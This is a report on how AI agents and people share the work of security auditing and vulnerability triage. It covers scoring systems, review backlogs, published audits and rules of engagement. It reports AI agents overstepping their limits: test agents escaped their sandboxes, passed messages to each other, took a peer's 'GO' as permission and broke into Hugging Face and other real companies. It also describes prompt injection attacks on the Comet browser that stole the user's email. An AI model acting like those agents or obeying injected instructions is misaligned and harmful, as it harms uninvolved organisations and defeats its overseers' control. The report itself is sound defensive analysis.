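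OWASP is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for agents. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. OWASP lists ten risks, including tool misuse and manipulation of an agent's goals, and treats an agent's characteristics as amplifying an underlying flaw. This makes sense for the invoice assistant, because hidden text would be harmless if the assistant could only read. But someone who starts from a CVSS score has to avoid counting the same characteristic twice. The score of 8.7 already reflects that nobody has to approve the assistant's messages.

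### Whether a model can make these judgments

The best argument that a model can judge exploitability and impact is that exploitability is largely a matter of searching. An agent can keep testing whether an attacker can reach a piece of code, which settings the attack needs and which other flaws would help, while people often give up on these questions too early. In the Vinyl Cache case, the maintainers had the correction but missed what it meant. Many facts about a deployment are also on record. An agent inside the company could look up whether HTTP/2 is on, which folders the invoice assistant can open and which senders it accepts, and then fill in the environmental answers that people tend to leave blank.

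Written guidance helps as well. Trail of Bits found that models rate everything as critical unless told otherwise. A general-purpose tool for filtering out false alarms had limited benefit, and a project's own documentation, threat model and severity criteria helped most. The security documentation of PyCA, a group that maintains cryptographic software for Python, was "dramatically effective" at reducing false positives. Trail of Bits gives no figures, but the finding suggests that some poor ratings come from missing information rather than poor reasoning.

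The opposing argument starts from that missing information. One maintainer quoted by Trail of Bits says that other AI-generated reports are usually right that there is a bug but "almost always wrong about the security model of our project". Trail of Bits used the quotation to promote its own, human-reviewed reports, but it is consistent with the gap between real and severe findings in Anthropic's figures. Maintainers decide what a project promises its users, and the code may not reveal what they decided.

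The impact depends even more on facts from outside the software. The supplier list might already be public because the organisation is a government body that has to publish its contracts, or it might reveal an unannounced merger. A model could use either fact if given it, but someone first has to realise that it matters. Some relevant facts are unlikely to be documented, such as a clerk's habit of approving hundreds of messages a day without reading them.

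## How much people can check, and how well

Human review, like every other part of an audit, has a limited capacity and an error rate. AI tools now produce findings faster than people can check them, and people make more mistakes when they hurry. Security reviewers can also get into the habit of approving findings without reading them.

### How a queue grows

Suppose a company receives 40 reports of weaknesses a week and its two reviewers can check 50 between them. If the number of reports doubles to 80 and the company hires nobody, the queue grows by 30 a week. After ten weeks, 300 reports are waiting, and a new one will wait six weeks before anyone opens it. After a year, the delay is about seven months.

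The reviewers could keep up by spending less time on each report. A check that used to take 45 minutes would have to take 28. The queue would disappear, but the reviewers would probably make more mistakes, and those are harder to notice than a queue.

The company could instead let an AI agent close half the reports, which would leave people with the original 40. If one closure in 50 were wrong, the agent would discard about 40 real weaknesses a year.

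*Agents vs. agents* (2026), from the search and security software company Elastic, estimates that a senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report. Elastic received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Checking them all by hand would take roughly one engineer's full working time for those six months. In Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), a software maintainer describes receiving 20 to 40 reports a week, almost all written by AI. At Elastic's rate, checking those would take 10 to 40 hours a week.

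Much smaller numbers can overwhelm an open-source project. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) explains that just over 30 reports in a month were more than the project's security team could handle. The team began to require a good record on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, and in February stopped accepting reports there from researchers with no record. Newcomers can still contact the team through a chat service, but reporting a serious flaw is now harder for them.

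### Closing reports automatically

The bug bounty platforms have turned to AI for help. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) gives figures for HackerOne, where Tony Lee is vice president of operations. *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026), a news story, quotes figures from two platforms that specialise in cryptocurrency software.

| Platform | Reports received | What AI does | Who published the figures |
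|---|---|---|---|
| HackenProof | About 6,100 a month in the third quarter of 2026, 2.4 times the number in December 2025 | Triages 70% without a person | HackenProof, quoted by Ng |
| HackerOne | Third quarter up 22% on the second and 130% on a year earlier | Handles close to 50% | HackerOne, in Lee |
| Immunefi | Up 136% on a year earlier in the first nine months | Flags duplicates before submission | Immunefi, quoted by Ng |

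HackenProof's figures imply that people handle about 1,830 reports a month, fewer than the 2,540 or so that the company received in December. The company aims to automate 85% by the end of the year. HackerOne's analysts probably have at least as much to do as before, because they handle half the reports and the volume has more than doubled. Their work is also harder, since the agents take the clear cases, such as spam and duplicates.

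All these figures come from the platforms themselves, and neither Lee nor Ng says how often the AI wrongly closes a valid report. Lee says HackerOne's agents match or beat its human analysts on these simpler verdicts, but doesn't say how often the analysts are wrong. If HackenProof's AI got 1% of its cases wrong, it would misjudge about 43 reports a month.

HackerOne has an appeal route. If a researcher comments on an automatically closed report, a person reviews it, and customers can reopen any report. This corrects a mistake only if someone objects, so the mistake stays undiscovered if the researcher gives up. Someone running an automated tool could also object to every closure, which would send all their closed reports back to people.

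Elastic uses an AI agent that recommends a verdict on each vulnerability report for about $2, and a person makes the final decision. The agent's recommendations matched the human decisions on 85% of 764 past reports. In a sample of 300, people had accepted 68% of the reports that the agent recommended accepting, up from 52% before Elastic refined its rules. A larger test showed that the agent recommended rejecting more genuine reports than Elastic had expected, because it was too strict about cross-site scripting, a type of flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. Elastic's agent and engineers see only the reports that HackerOne's AI passes on.

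Faster triage may just move the queue to the people who fix the software. In an April press release, HackerOne (2026) said that about 25% of findings were confirmed as exploitable, and that this share had held steady as submissions grew. So the number of exploitable findings must have grown too. In its *Security Research Report 2026*, HackerOne (2026) found that organisations fix critical vulnerabilities 61% faster than two years ago, but their backlog of valid, unresolved findings has grown by 131%.

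### Who pays for a false positive

A false report may take seconds to generate and an hour to reject, so the person who receives it usually does most of the work. GitHub's Security Lab, which developed the taskflows, tries to do that work itself. Stöckli told Help Net Security that a researcher validates every report by hand, decides whether it is worth sending and generally drops the less severe findings. Each report includes a proof of concept. The researchers usually send it from their own accounts, answer the maintainers' questions, and help write and test the fix.

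Stöckli thinks this combination contributes to the lab's 95% fix rate. With a rate that high, very few of the lab's reports can be false positives, because maintainers seldom fix something that isn't broken. The rate doesn't directly measure accuracy, though, because the lab selects serious flaws and helps to repair them. Stöckli doesn't say how many of the agents' findings the researchers reject before reporting the rest, so it's unclear how much work they save the maintainers.

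The lab can report only as many findings as its researchers can validate, and validation was also the slowest step in Forescout's search. A company that scans thousands of projects would need far more staff to work this way.

Firedancer, which makes software for the Solana cryptocurrency network, charges the sender instead. Since October, researchers who want a reward have had to destroy one unit of the currency for each report. Ng writes that they lose it even if the report is a duplicate. This should deter people who submit hundreds of unchecked reports, but it also penalises careful researchers, who can't know whether someone else has already reported the flaw.

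Wrongly closing a real report costs the software's users the most. They remain exposed to the flaw and don't know that anyone reported it.

### How consistently people rate severity

Even a reviewer with enough time may be inconsistent. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to each score four weaknesses with version 3.1, then the current version.

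In one case, an attacker plants harmful code on a web page, and the code runs when anyone visits. Under the official guidance, this attack requires user interaction because the victim has to open the page, but only 58% of participants chose that answer. Participants also split about 60 to 40 on whether a flaw affects other parts of the system, for every weakness where the researchers analysed that question. One participant compared asking ten people about it to tossing ten coins. Version 4 of CVSS has since dropped the question.

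Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same weaknesses again, and 68% changed the severity of at least one. The share of individual ratings that changed was lower, at 43% (51 of 118). The researchers had deliberately picked difficult cases. Two of the four weaknesses in the follow-up were missing precautions that do no harm on their own, so some participants doubted that CVSS should apply to them.

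Years of experience with CVSS did not affect how accurately participants scored. Those who consulted the official documents while scoring were more accurate, but about 30% of participants had never read them. Participants took a median of five minutes per score.

Outside reviewers gave real flaws the same severity as Claude Mythos Preview at most 69% of the time. People in the follow-up study agreed with their own earlier ratings only 57% of the time, so some disagreement would remain even if the model were as good as an expert. Because the two studies used different flaws, these figures don't show that the model is more consistent than people.

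Organisations disagree as much as individuals do. Software vendors and other bodies can register a flaw in the public catalogue and score it, and the US government's database, the NVD, often adds its own score. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared the two scores for about 44,000 flaws and found that they differed for about 61%. Microsoft was also inconsistent, giving at least two different sets of answers in 75 of 159 groups of flaws with the same description, type and affected product.

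Not all of these differences are errors. One supplier may turn on a protection by default that another leaves off, and a short description may omit the detail that distinguishes two flaws. Disagreement has apparently fallen sharply since 2025, but that count treats a flaw as agreement if the NVD never scored it.

A thorough check can catch errors in published ratings, as it did in the study's case of a flaw in runC, a program that runs software in isolated containers. Of the four organisations that had published ratings, three said the attacker needs no special privileges and one said a low level. Two analysts told Zhang and colleagues that the attacker needs administrator rights inside the container. They knew this because they had built and carried out the attack, whereas outside scorers often have only a description.

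### Accepting an automated verdict

People are also prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's advice without checking it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people skip independent checks more often when they have a lot to think about. A growing queue can therefore cause mistakes as well as delays.

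Asking the AI to explain its verdict may increase over-reliance, which means accepting its advice even when it is wrong. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, cite research in which explanations had this effect, but also evidence that explanations help when checking an answer is easier than working it out alone. A proof of concept meets that condition, because the reviewer can run it. An argument that no attacker could reach a piece of code usually doesn't, because checking it may take as long as redoing the analysis.

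Another remedy in the research is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Elastic applies this rule to a second AI agent, which must score each report before reading the first agent's analysis. But the human engineer receives both agents' conclusions in one comment. Elastic could better judge how much that comment influences people if an engineer scored a few reports before opening it.

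Liu and Gao found a related bias in AI models in their own experiment. They gave models pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, along with notes from a code analysis tool, some of which they had falsified. The models found up to 19 percentage points fewer of the real vulnerabilities when a note falsely stated that a safety check was present. False notes that a check was missing never significantly reduced their accuracy, because the models looked for the check and found it.

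When notes falsely said that code was safe, verifying each note in a separate step raised one model's accuracy by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, and that gain could be due to chance. The experiment tested notes about single functions, not bug bounty reports. But if the same bias affects reviews of those reports, a second AI reviewer will be least likely to challenge a verdict that a report is harmless. Platforms now let agents give that verdict without a person involved.

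### Auditors who worked with AI at each stage

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people share the audit of an AI product with AI agents. They built a system in which one agent suggests attacks, another looks for failures in the product's replies, a third drafts the report, and a fourth groups finished reports for the team responsible for the product. The auditor can edit or reject the first three agents' work. The researchers left two jobs entirely to people: reading the replies to decide what to try next, and judging which findings matter.

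A test published in September 2026 involved 71 students, most of whom had never done any red teaming. Each student attacked a shopping assistant for 12 minutes with the agents' help and for 12 minutes without it. Their average success rate was 14.2% with help and 4.0% without. But the students decided what counted as a success, so some of the increase may have come from an agent telling them that an attack had worked.

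The suggested attacks gave students more ideas. Each student tried an average of 3.3 kinds of attack with the suggestions and 2.5 without them, although the group as a whole covered every kind both times. Some students also found that they began to imitate the suggestions when they wrote their own attacks.

The students changed very little of what the other two agents produced. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without edits. When the second agent flagged a failure, they recorded the same category 96% of the time. They rated 43% of the assistant's replies as high or critical severity with the agents' help, but only 14% without it. One student said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

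The agent flagged 275 of the 310 attempts, but the students counted only 51 as successful attacks. In many cases they seem to have kept the agent's label without accepting that the attack had worked. No independent expert reviewed the conversations, so it isn't clear how many of the labels were right. Students with 12 minutes and nothing at stake may defer to the agent more readily than professionals would.

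### Where red teamers say expertise enters

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI systems or worked closely with those who did. Of 15 red teamers, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available, which some described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One interviewee expected that experts would still be needed for the "cold start", when nobody has yet collected examples for a field. Experts would supply the first attacks and principles, which developers could then use to train tools. Automated attackers have improved a great deal since these interviews, so the red teamers' distrust is weaker evidence about current tools than the cold-start point is.

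The study's findings about authority are less likely to be out of date. Testing usually began after developers had built the product, when a serious finding would be expensive to fix. One red team consisted of four part-time interns. One red teamer's boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win, and managers ordered another team to stop its attacks after it found a flaw in the system's basic design.

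Some organisations also used experts for work that needed little expertise. An outside specialist in risk management received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and had to test whether a government chatbot would produce them. A program could do most of that, and the specialist's knowledge of other risks went unused.

### When a human check adds information

A check is useful if the reviewer can learn something that the tool's output didn't include, and if the result can change what happens next. The analysts who attacked runC met the first condition by trying the attack themselves. An employee may meet it by knowing what the organisation depends on. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) tested four AI models on triage and found that they were worse at judging a flaw's effect on an organisation's mission and on people's wellbeing than at judging whether attackers were exploiting it.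 A company with little time for review could therefore give its staff the questions about its own business first.

A check is mostly a formality if the reviewer reads only the tool's summary and approves it. It is also a formality if managers have already decided to release the product, however carefully the reviewer works.

A company can't tell which kind of check it has from how often reviewers agree with the tool. Suppose the tool gives 100 verdicts, 10 of them wrong. A reviewer who approves everything agrees with all 100 and leaves 10 errors. A careful reviewer who corrects eight of the errors and wrongly overturns two good verdicts agrees with 90 and leaves four errors.

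A company could measure its reviewers by mixing in cases whose answers it already knows. It could measure automatic closures by having someone re-examine a random sample without seeing the AI's reasons. If that person found no mistakes in 300 closures, the true error rate would probably be below 1%. At ten minutes each, those checks would take 50 hours, using up some of the time that automation had saved. The company with the invoice assistant could test its clerk with less work, by putting a message with a fictional supplier's bank details in the approval queue and seeing whether the clerk stops it.

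## What audit reports show about who did what

A customer usually learns how an audit was done only from the auditor's report. Many published accounts credit "our agents" with a discovery but give few details of what people did before, during and after the search. The UK's AI Security Institute has published one of the more informative accounts, which describes an audit of its own computer systems.

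### Three ways of auditing one cloud platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which the institute's engineers and security staff used AI models to look for faulty settings in its research platform, which is ordinary software running on Amazon's cloud service. The staff attacked a staging copy that is separate from the live platform and contains no real data. They assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access to one machine and wanted more privileges, other researchers' data or login credentials.

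They tried three approaches, each of which took more human work to set up than the one before:

- *Source code review*. They pointed a commercial coding agent at the source code and asked it to act as a security reviewer.
- *Autonomous probing*. They built a test in which an agent started with a researcher's access to the staging copy and had to reach information that a researcher shouldn't be able to read.
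- *Guided red teaming*. A security researcher worked alongside a coding agent and approved each action before it ran. The researcher followed the most promising leads by hand while the agent kept looking for others.

Source code review produced the most findings rated high or critical. But an experienced engineer who knew the code found that many were less serious than the model had reported, or impossible to exploit in practice. Some described compromises that the designers had made deliberately, and in others the model had missed protections elsewhere in the code. Separating these from the important findings required the institute's most experienced engineers, so source code review used the most human time overall, although it was the easiest approach to start.

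Autonomous probing and guided red teaming both found the same serious flaw in how the platform separates its users. An attacker could combine five steps to reach other people's work and data without those people doing anything. The engineers could follow the path but considered it unintuitive, and they doubt a routine review would have caught the flaw. The flaw was probably easier to confirm than a suspicion about the source code, because the attack had already worked on a running system.

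AISI concludes that the methods with more human investment gave more conclusive results. By investment it means the work of setting up the test or guiding the agent, so this only seems to contradict its finding about source code review. When people defined the attacker's starting point and goal in advance, they had less to sort out afterwards.

One model found the five-step attack for less than £150 in model fees, and the whole project used less than £1,000. Neither figure includes salaries, and two weeks of work by several staff would cost much more. The £150 may also exclude failed runs.

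AISI doesn't name the models, count the candidate findings or give the hours spent on each approach. It also doesn't say whether the researcher in the guided session had already seen the autonomous agent's findings, or whether the agent had been given the researcher's. If either happened, the second discovery would be weak evidence that the two methods work equally well.

The exercise also tested AISI's defences. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one detected its repeated attempts to obtain credentials and some unexpected network traffic. The OWASP Gen AI Security Project found that autonomous attacks were noisier than human-guided ones, but AISI reports no detection results for its guided session.

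The engineers already knew which compromises were deliberate. An outside auditor would have had to ask them or report those compromises as findings.

### Six months of building tools for the Miden audit

Trail of Bits used AI mainly to prepare for an audit of ordinary software. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes the company's review of part of Miden, a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, which runs a program and produces a mathematical proof that it ran correctly. Others can then check the result without rerunning the program or seeing its private data. The *prover* is the party that runs the program and produces the proof.

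The auditors had to examine a library of cryptographic code written in Miden's own assembly language. They had never seen the language before, and hardly any tools existed to help them. Its instructions take their inputs from the top of a stack of values and put the results back there without naming them, so a reader has to keep track of the whole stack to know what each line does.

Miden's developers approached Trail of Bits in late 2025, before the code was finished, so the auditors had six months to prepare. They asked themselves how to use that time, and their budget for AI models, to find as many bugs as possible. They then had agents build four tools:

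- an extension for their code editor, which explains each instruction and shows where the code defines and uses each procedure
- a *decompiler*, which translates the assembly code into something easier to read
- a static analysis engine for the language
- a model of the virtual machine in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof

Dahlgren reports that Claude built a working version of the editor extension within a few days. The decompiler took months and more than 100 AI-written changes. Many procedures don't declare how many values they take or return, and a loop can leave the stack at a different height each time it runs. If the decompiler got one procedure wrong, it would also get every procedure that used it wrong. The auditors realised they couldn't translate everything correctly, so they chose a well-defined part of the language and required correct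 output for that.

They also decided how the agents would check each other. Claude planned and wrote the code, and OpenAI's Codex reviewed it. After each new feature, agents translated a random selection of procedures and compared the results with the originals. Any mistake became a permanent test that later versions had to pass. Kettle likewise found that corrections to the HTTP Terminator lasted only if he put them into fixed code.

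The tools found real security flaws. In the most striking one, the program accepted a value from the prover without checking it, so a dishonest prover could have forged the Falcon digital signatures that protect Miden accounts and stolen the owners' money. The work in Lean also produced 95 machine-checked proofs that procedures in the library are correct.

A proof of this kind is much stronger evidence than an AI judge's opinion, but it still depends on what somebody chose to prove. If the statement being proved leaves out an important property, the proof can be valid and the code still unsafe. The proofs also apply to a model of the virtual machine, so the model has to match the real machine.

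Agents wrote the audit tools over six months, and people chose which tools to build, how much they should cover and how to test them. Calling this either an AI audit or a human one would therefore be misleading. Once built, a static analyser can find a flaw without running a language model. The six months refer to calendar time, not hours worked.

The security company zkSecurity found a similar flaw by giving AI a more direct role. Chaliasos and Pham (2026) report in *AI meets Cryptography 2* that the company's AI auditor, zkao, examined OpenVM, another zero-knowledge virtual machine. One of OpenVM's libraries also accepted a value from the prover without checking it properly, which let a dishonest prover fake the result of a cryptographic check.

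They name the models they ran and say they first tried a simple prompt, then instructions that the company's experts maintain. They say the AI produced "a candidate finding, not a final report". People validated it, confirmed that an attacker could exploit it, worked out which projects it affected and contacted the developers. They needed only a quick look to decide that the finding was worth sending, because zkao had written a detailed report and a small proof of concept.

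*AI meets Cryptography 1* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026), which covers seven confirmed bugs in a Cloudflare library, clearly describes who did what, though some of the human work happened much earlier. In it, zkSecurity describes systematically building its researchers' expertise into its tool, zkao. That work would not appear in the hours for any single audit. zkSecurity is also developing zkao as a product, so it benefits when the tool gets the credit.

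### An outside audit of an AI browser

Perplexity, an AI search company, hired Trail of Bits to test its Comet browser before launch. Comet's AI assistant can read web pages and the user's browsing history, and can operate the browser much as a person would. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes the audit, which took place in April 2025.

The auditors started with a threat model. They divided the system into the user's computer, which holds browsing data and the cookies that keep the user logged in, and Perplexity's servers, which run the assistant. They then worked out how the assistant's tools could carry data between the two. The tools for opening pages and controlling the browser stood out, because an attacker who could influence them might reach any website where the user was logged in.

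This gave the testers a specific goal, which was to find out whether a page the attacker controlled could make the assistant send the user's Gmail messages to the attacker when the user asked for a summary of the page. They built five attacks that worked, using four techniques. They disguised the instructions in the malicious pages as directions for writing the summary, security checks, system messages or requests from the user.

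One attack worked only because the testers had accidentally misspelled words in a fake warning. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant identified the warning as fraudulent. An automated scan with only the corrected version would have recorded that the assistant resisted the attack. A tool that tries many variations might have found the version that worked.

Trail of Bits made five recommendations:

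1. Map where data and trust change hands before releasing the product.
2. Keep instructions separate from material that comes from outside.
3. Test regularly with a collection of prompt injection techniques.
4. Give the assistant only the permissions it needs.
5. Check and monitor what the assistant reads, as with any other untrusted input.

The account shows that the threat model guided the attacks, but it omits staff hours, the number of failed attempts, success rates and how much of the testing was automated. It therefore shows that an attacker could steal email, but not how reliably the attacks worked or how long a skilled person needed to develop them.

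Perplexity's head of security said the audit helped the company close these gaps before launch. According to PPC Land's *comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*, the browser company Brave disclosed in August 2025 that hidden text on web pages could still make Comet leak sensitive data, and other researchers reported more flaws by October. Chaikin and Sahib, who reported Brave's findings in *Agentic Browser Security*, were working on a competing assistant.

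These discoveries don't show that the audit was poor, because the fixes may have stopped the reported attacks but missed similar ones, or a later change to the browser may have introduced new weaknesses. A list of what the auditors had not tried would have helped tell these possibilities apart.

An audit of an AI product may also concern technology other than the model. When Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's Private Inference feature, its main lesson was that *trusted execution environments*, protected areas of a computer's hardware, are not a complete solution.

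Published audits are not a random sample. Trail of Bits publishes only the reports its clients clear for release, and a client has less reason to approve an embarrassing one.

### Cathedral's 12 hours inside Anthropic

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral told Anthropic that it had got into some of the company's internal systems while taking part in its bug bounty. Former employees of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting department, had founded Cathedral months earlier. The Washington Post reported on the findings. One widely repeated claim was that AI agents had needed less than 12 hours.

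Both companies agree that Cathedral got in through business software from other suppliers. Cathedral says its agents found ways to reach meeting transcripts, information on salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about advanced AI models.

Anthropic confirms that Cathedral reached a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems. These contained contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. Anthropic says Cathedral didn't reach its source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also says its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day.

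Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about the significance of the intrusion and about Cathedral's conduct. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic thinks Cathedral exaggerated the consequences for national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its data access to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and considered them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

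The 12-hour figure excludes earlier work. Anthropic says Cathedral spent several days trying to get into Anthropic's software before moving on to the suppliers' products, according to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* adds that human researchers made these failed attempts before Cathedral deployed its agents.

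Cathedral changed the target when it moved from people to agents, so the results TechRadar describes don't show that the agents were better at breaking in. The people failed against Anthropic's own software, while the agents succeeded against other companies' products, which may have been much easier to break into. Given the same target, the people and the agents might have had the same result.

It matters who decided to change targets. If a researcher noticed that Anthropic used a particular product and pointed the agents at it, a person made the most important choice. If the agents worked this out themselves, they did something no automated attacker did in the four comparisons of human and automated attacks. People may also have supplied a list of Anthropic's suppliers, approved individual steps, or stopped the agents and restarted them with better instructions.

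Playtech's *Agenții AI ai unui startup asociat lui Elon Musk ar fi spart*, a Romanian news report, notes that the published account has too little technical detail to show how much the agents did alone. The claim that "AI agents broke in within 12 hours" may well be true, but it fits almost any division of work between the agents and people. Cathedral has a reason to emphasise the agents because it sells AI-driven security services. The days of failure suggest that Anthropic's software held up, which gives Anthropic a reason to mention them.

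### What OWASP asks for

Guidance on audits covers some of these gaps. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published in October, divides a test of an AI system into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping possible attack routes, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. It emphasises reproducible findings and measurable outcomes.

The published audits meet these aims to different degrees. The Miden auditors released their tools and proofs, so other people can run them. Trail of Bits described its attacks on Comet in detail and demonstrated a specific harm, the theft of email, but did not report how often the attacks worked. AISI published costs and the number of steps in its main attack but did not describe the steps. That makes the attack harder to reproduce, though an organisation has good reason not to publish details of its own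 defences. The press accounts of Cathedral's work contain nothing that outsiders could reproduce.

OWASP has also written criteria for choosing a company or tool to test AI systems. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026), human verification of high-severity findings is a core expectation. OWASP advises buyers to look for clear metrics and an explanation of what each failure means for the business. It also advises them to be suspicious of promises of one-click testing or complete coverage, of standard jailbreak collections presented as original work, and of tests that examine a model's answers but not its use of tools.

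A report could meet these sensible demands without showing how much people contributed. A finding is just as reproducible whether a person or an agent made it. OWASP's *AI security testing* allows testers to carry out attacks manually or automatically, and a reader needs to know which they did.

Ordinary audit reports already disclose some of the basic facts. OpenZeppelin (2026), for example, makes clear that the company tested its own product, a program developed for use with Miden. The summary gives the dates (4 to 10 February), the version of the code, the testers' access and the parts they focused on. It also lists four issues by severity, all resolved. A report on an AI-assisted audit needs the same information, plus an account of how people and AI divided the work.

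Here is what the public accounts of three of these cases disclose:

| | AISI's platform | Comet | Anthropic's business systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| Confirmed findings | Several, including a five-step attack | Five attacks using four techniques | Access to some systems, which Anthropic confirmed |
| Human time | Two weeks in total, and which approach took longest | Not given | "Several days" before the switch, then unknown |
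| Who chose the targets and methods | AISI's staff | Perplexity and the auditors | Unclear for the suppliers' software |
| Model and budget | Under £1,000, models not named | Not given | Not given |

### Facts that show how autonomous a tool was

Suppose a vendor announces that its AI agent found four weaknesses in the invoice assistant in six hours. The announcement could describe an agent that worked almost alone or one that needed constant help. A reader needs these facts to judge it:

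- *The number of candidates and of confirmed findings.* Four real weaknesses among five candidates would save the customer work, while four among 200 could create a great deal of it. Forescout published these counts for each stage of its search. Trail of Bits advertises that its AI-assisted auditors find 200 bugs a week "on the right engagements", a figure that is hard to interpret without the number of auditors, the severity of the bugs and the results on other engagements.
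- *Human hours at each stage.* The agent's six hours might follow two weeks of preparation and come before 30 hours of checking. The report should give separate figures for preparing, guiding the search, confirming findings and judging impact. It should also separate the cost of building a reusable tool from the cost of using it, because later customers will need only the second.
- *Who chose the targets and methods.* If a tester told the agent to hide instructions in an invoice, the agent only had to write an attack that worked. It did much more if it decided by itself that invoices were a good way in. The report should also mention any occasion when somebody picked a lead, corrected the agent or restarted it.
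- *Who confirmed the findings, and how.* "Confirmed" might mean that the agent was satisfied, that a second model agreed, that a fixed check passed or that a person repeated the attack from an outside address. If people checked only the high-severity findings, the report should give the number they didn't check.
- *The model and the budget.* The reader needs the model's version, the harness, the tools and information the agent received, and the cost of all its runs, including those that failed. If the agent succeeded in one run out of 20, the six hours might cover only that run.
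- *What was not tested.* The agent may have tried invoices but no other emails, or attacked a copy of the assistant without the company's mail filter. An empty results page looks the same whether the agent tested a route thoroughly or never tried it.

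## Permission, scope and stopping when tools act on live systems

An agent that finds a working password can usually log in with it immediately, but its permission to do so depends on who owns the account and what the owner has agreed to. Only a person with authority over the system can permit someone to use a flaw, even after a test has shown that the flaw exists.

Kettle's agents attacked websites they had no permission to test. Cathedral and Anthropic dispute what the bug bounty rules allowed. In more serious cases in 2026, agents taking hacking tests broke into companies that had nothing to do with the tests.

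### Decisions that people reserve

Some of these decisions come before an audit starts, and others come up in the middle of it:

- *Which systems are in scope*. The company with the invoice assistant can't permit attacks on its suppliers' systems.
- *Whether to exploit a flaw*. A demonstration may crash a live system or expose real data, so the client may prefer weaker proof.
- *Whether to use credentials found along the way*. A password in an old email may open somebody else's system.
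- *When to stop*. The tester may have enough evidence, may have caused damage, or may have reached the wrong target.
- *Whom to tell*. Besides the client, this may include the maker of the flawed software and anyone whose data the tester has seen.

An agent can follow the answers once it has them. In the 2026 cases, people had often not given any.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that involve attacking ordinary software. To measure the models' full ability, it ran them without the safeguards of its commercial products, in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents exploited a shared internal service to reach the internet and leave each other messages. Looking for answers to their tasks, they identified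 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, as a possible source.

Between 10 and 13 July, the agents used exposed logins and newly discovered flaws to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack.

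OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI shut down the compromised service and blocked the known routes. It resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents found a new way out the next day.

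Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company blamed an autonomous agent but didn't know which model was behind it. OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, 11 days after the agents regained internet access. OpenAI connected its own models to the intrusion on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

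Some of the agents considered whether they had permission. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". Another paused because its task didn't cover real systems. A different agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. Other agents refused to take part.

The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Most already had the right answer but wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had got it.

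OpenAI stopped all use of the model mainly responsible, locked away its weights and restricted network access from its research systems. It also began monitoring the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and OpenAI reported significant costs and delays to its research.

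### The tests that Irregular built

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, all in tests built by Irregular, which also worked with Wiz Research on the website challenges. Each agent had to find a flag in a fictional company's network. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it open. Nobody had told the agents where they could and couldn't look.

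Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran in the hour or so it was online. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third company and stopped when it identified the target as real.

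The earliest of these cases dated from April. Anthropic found them on 24 July and contacted the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

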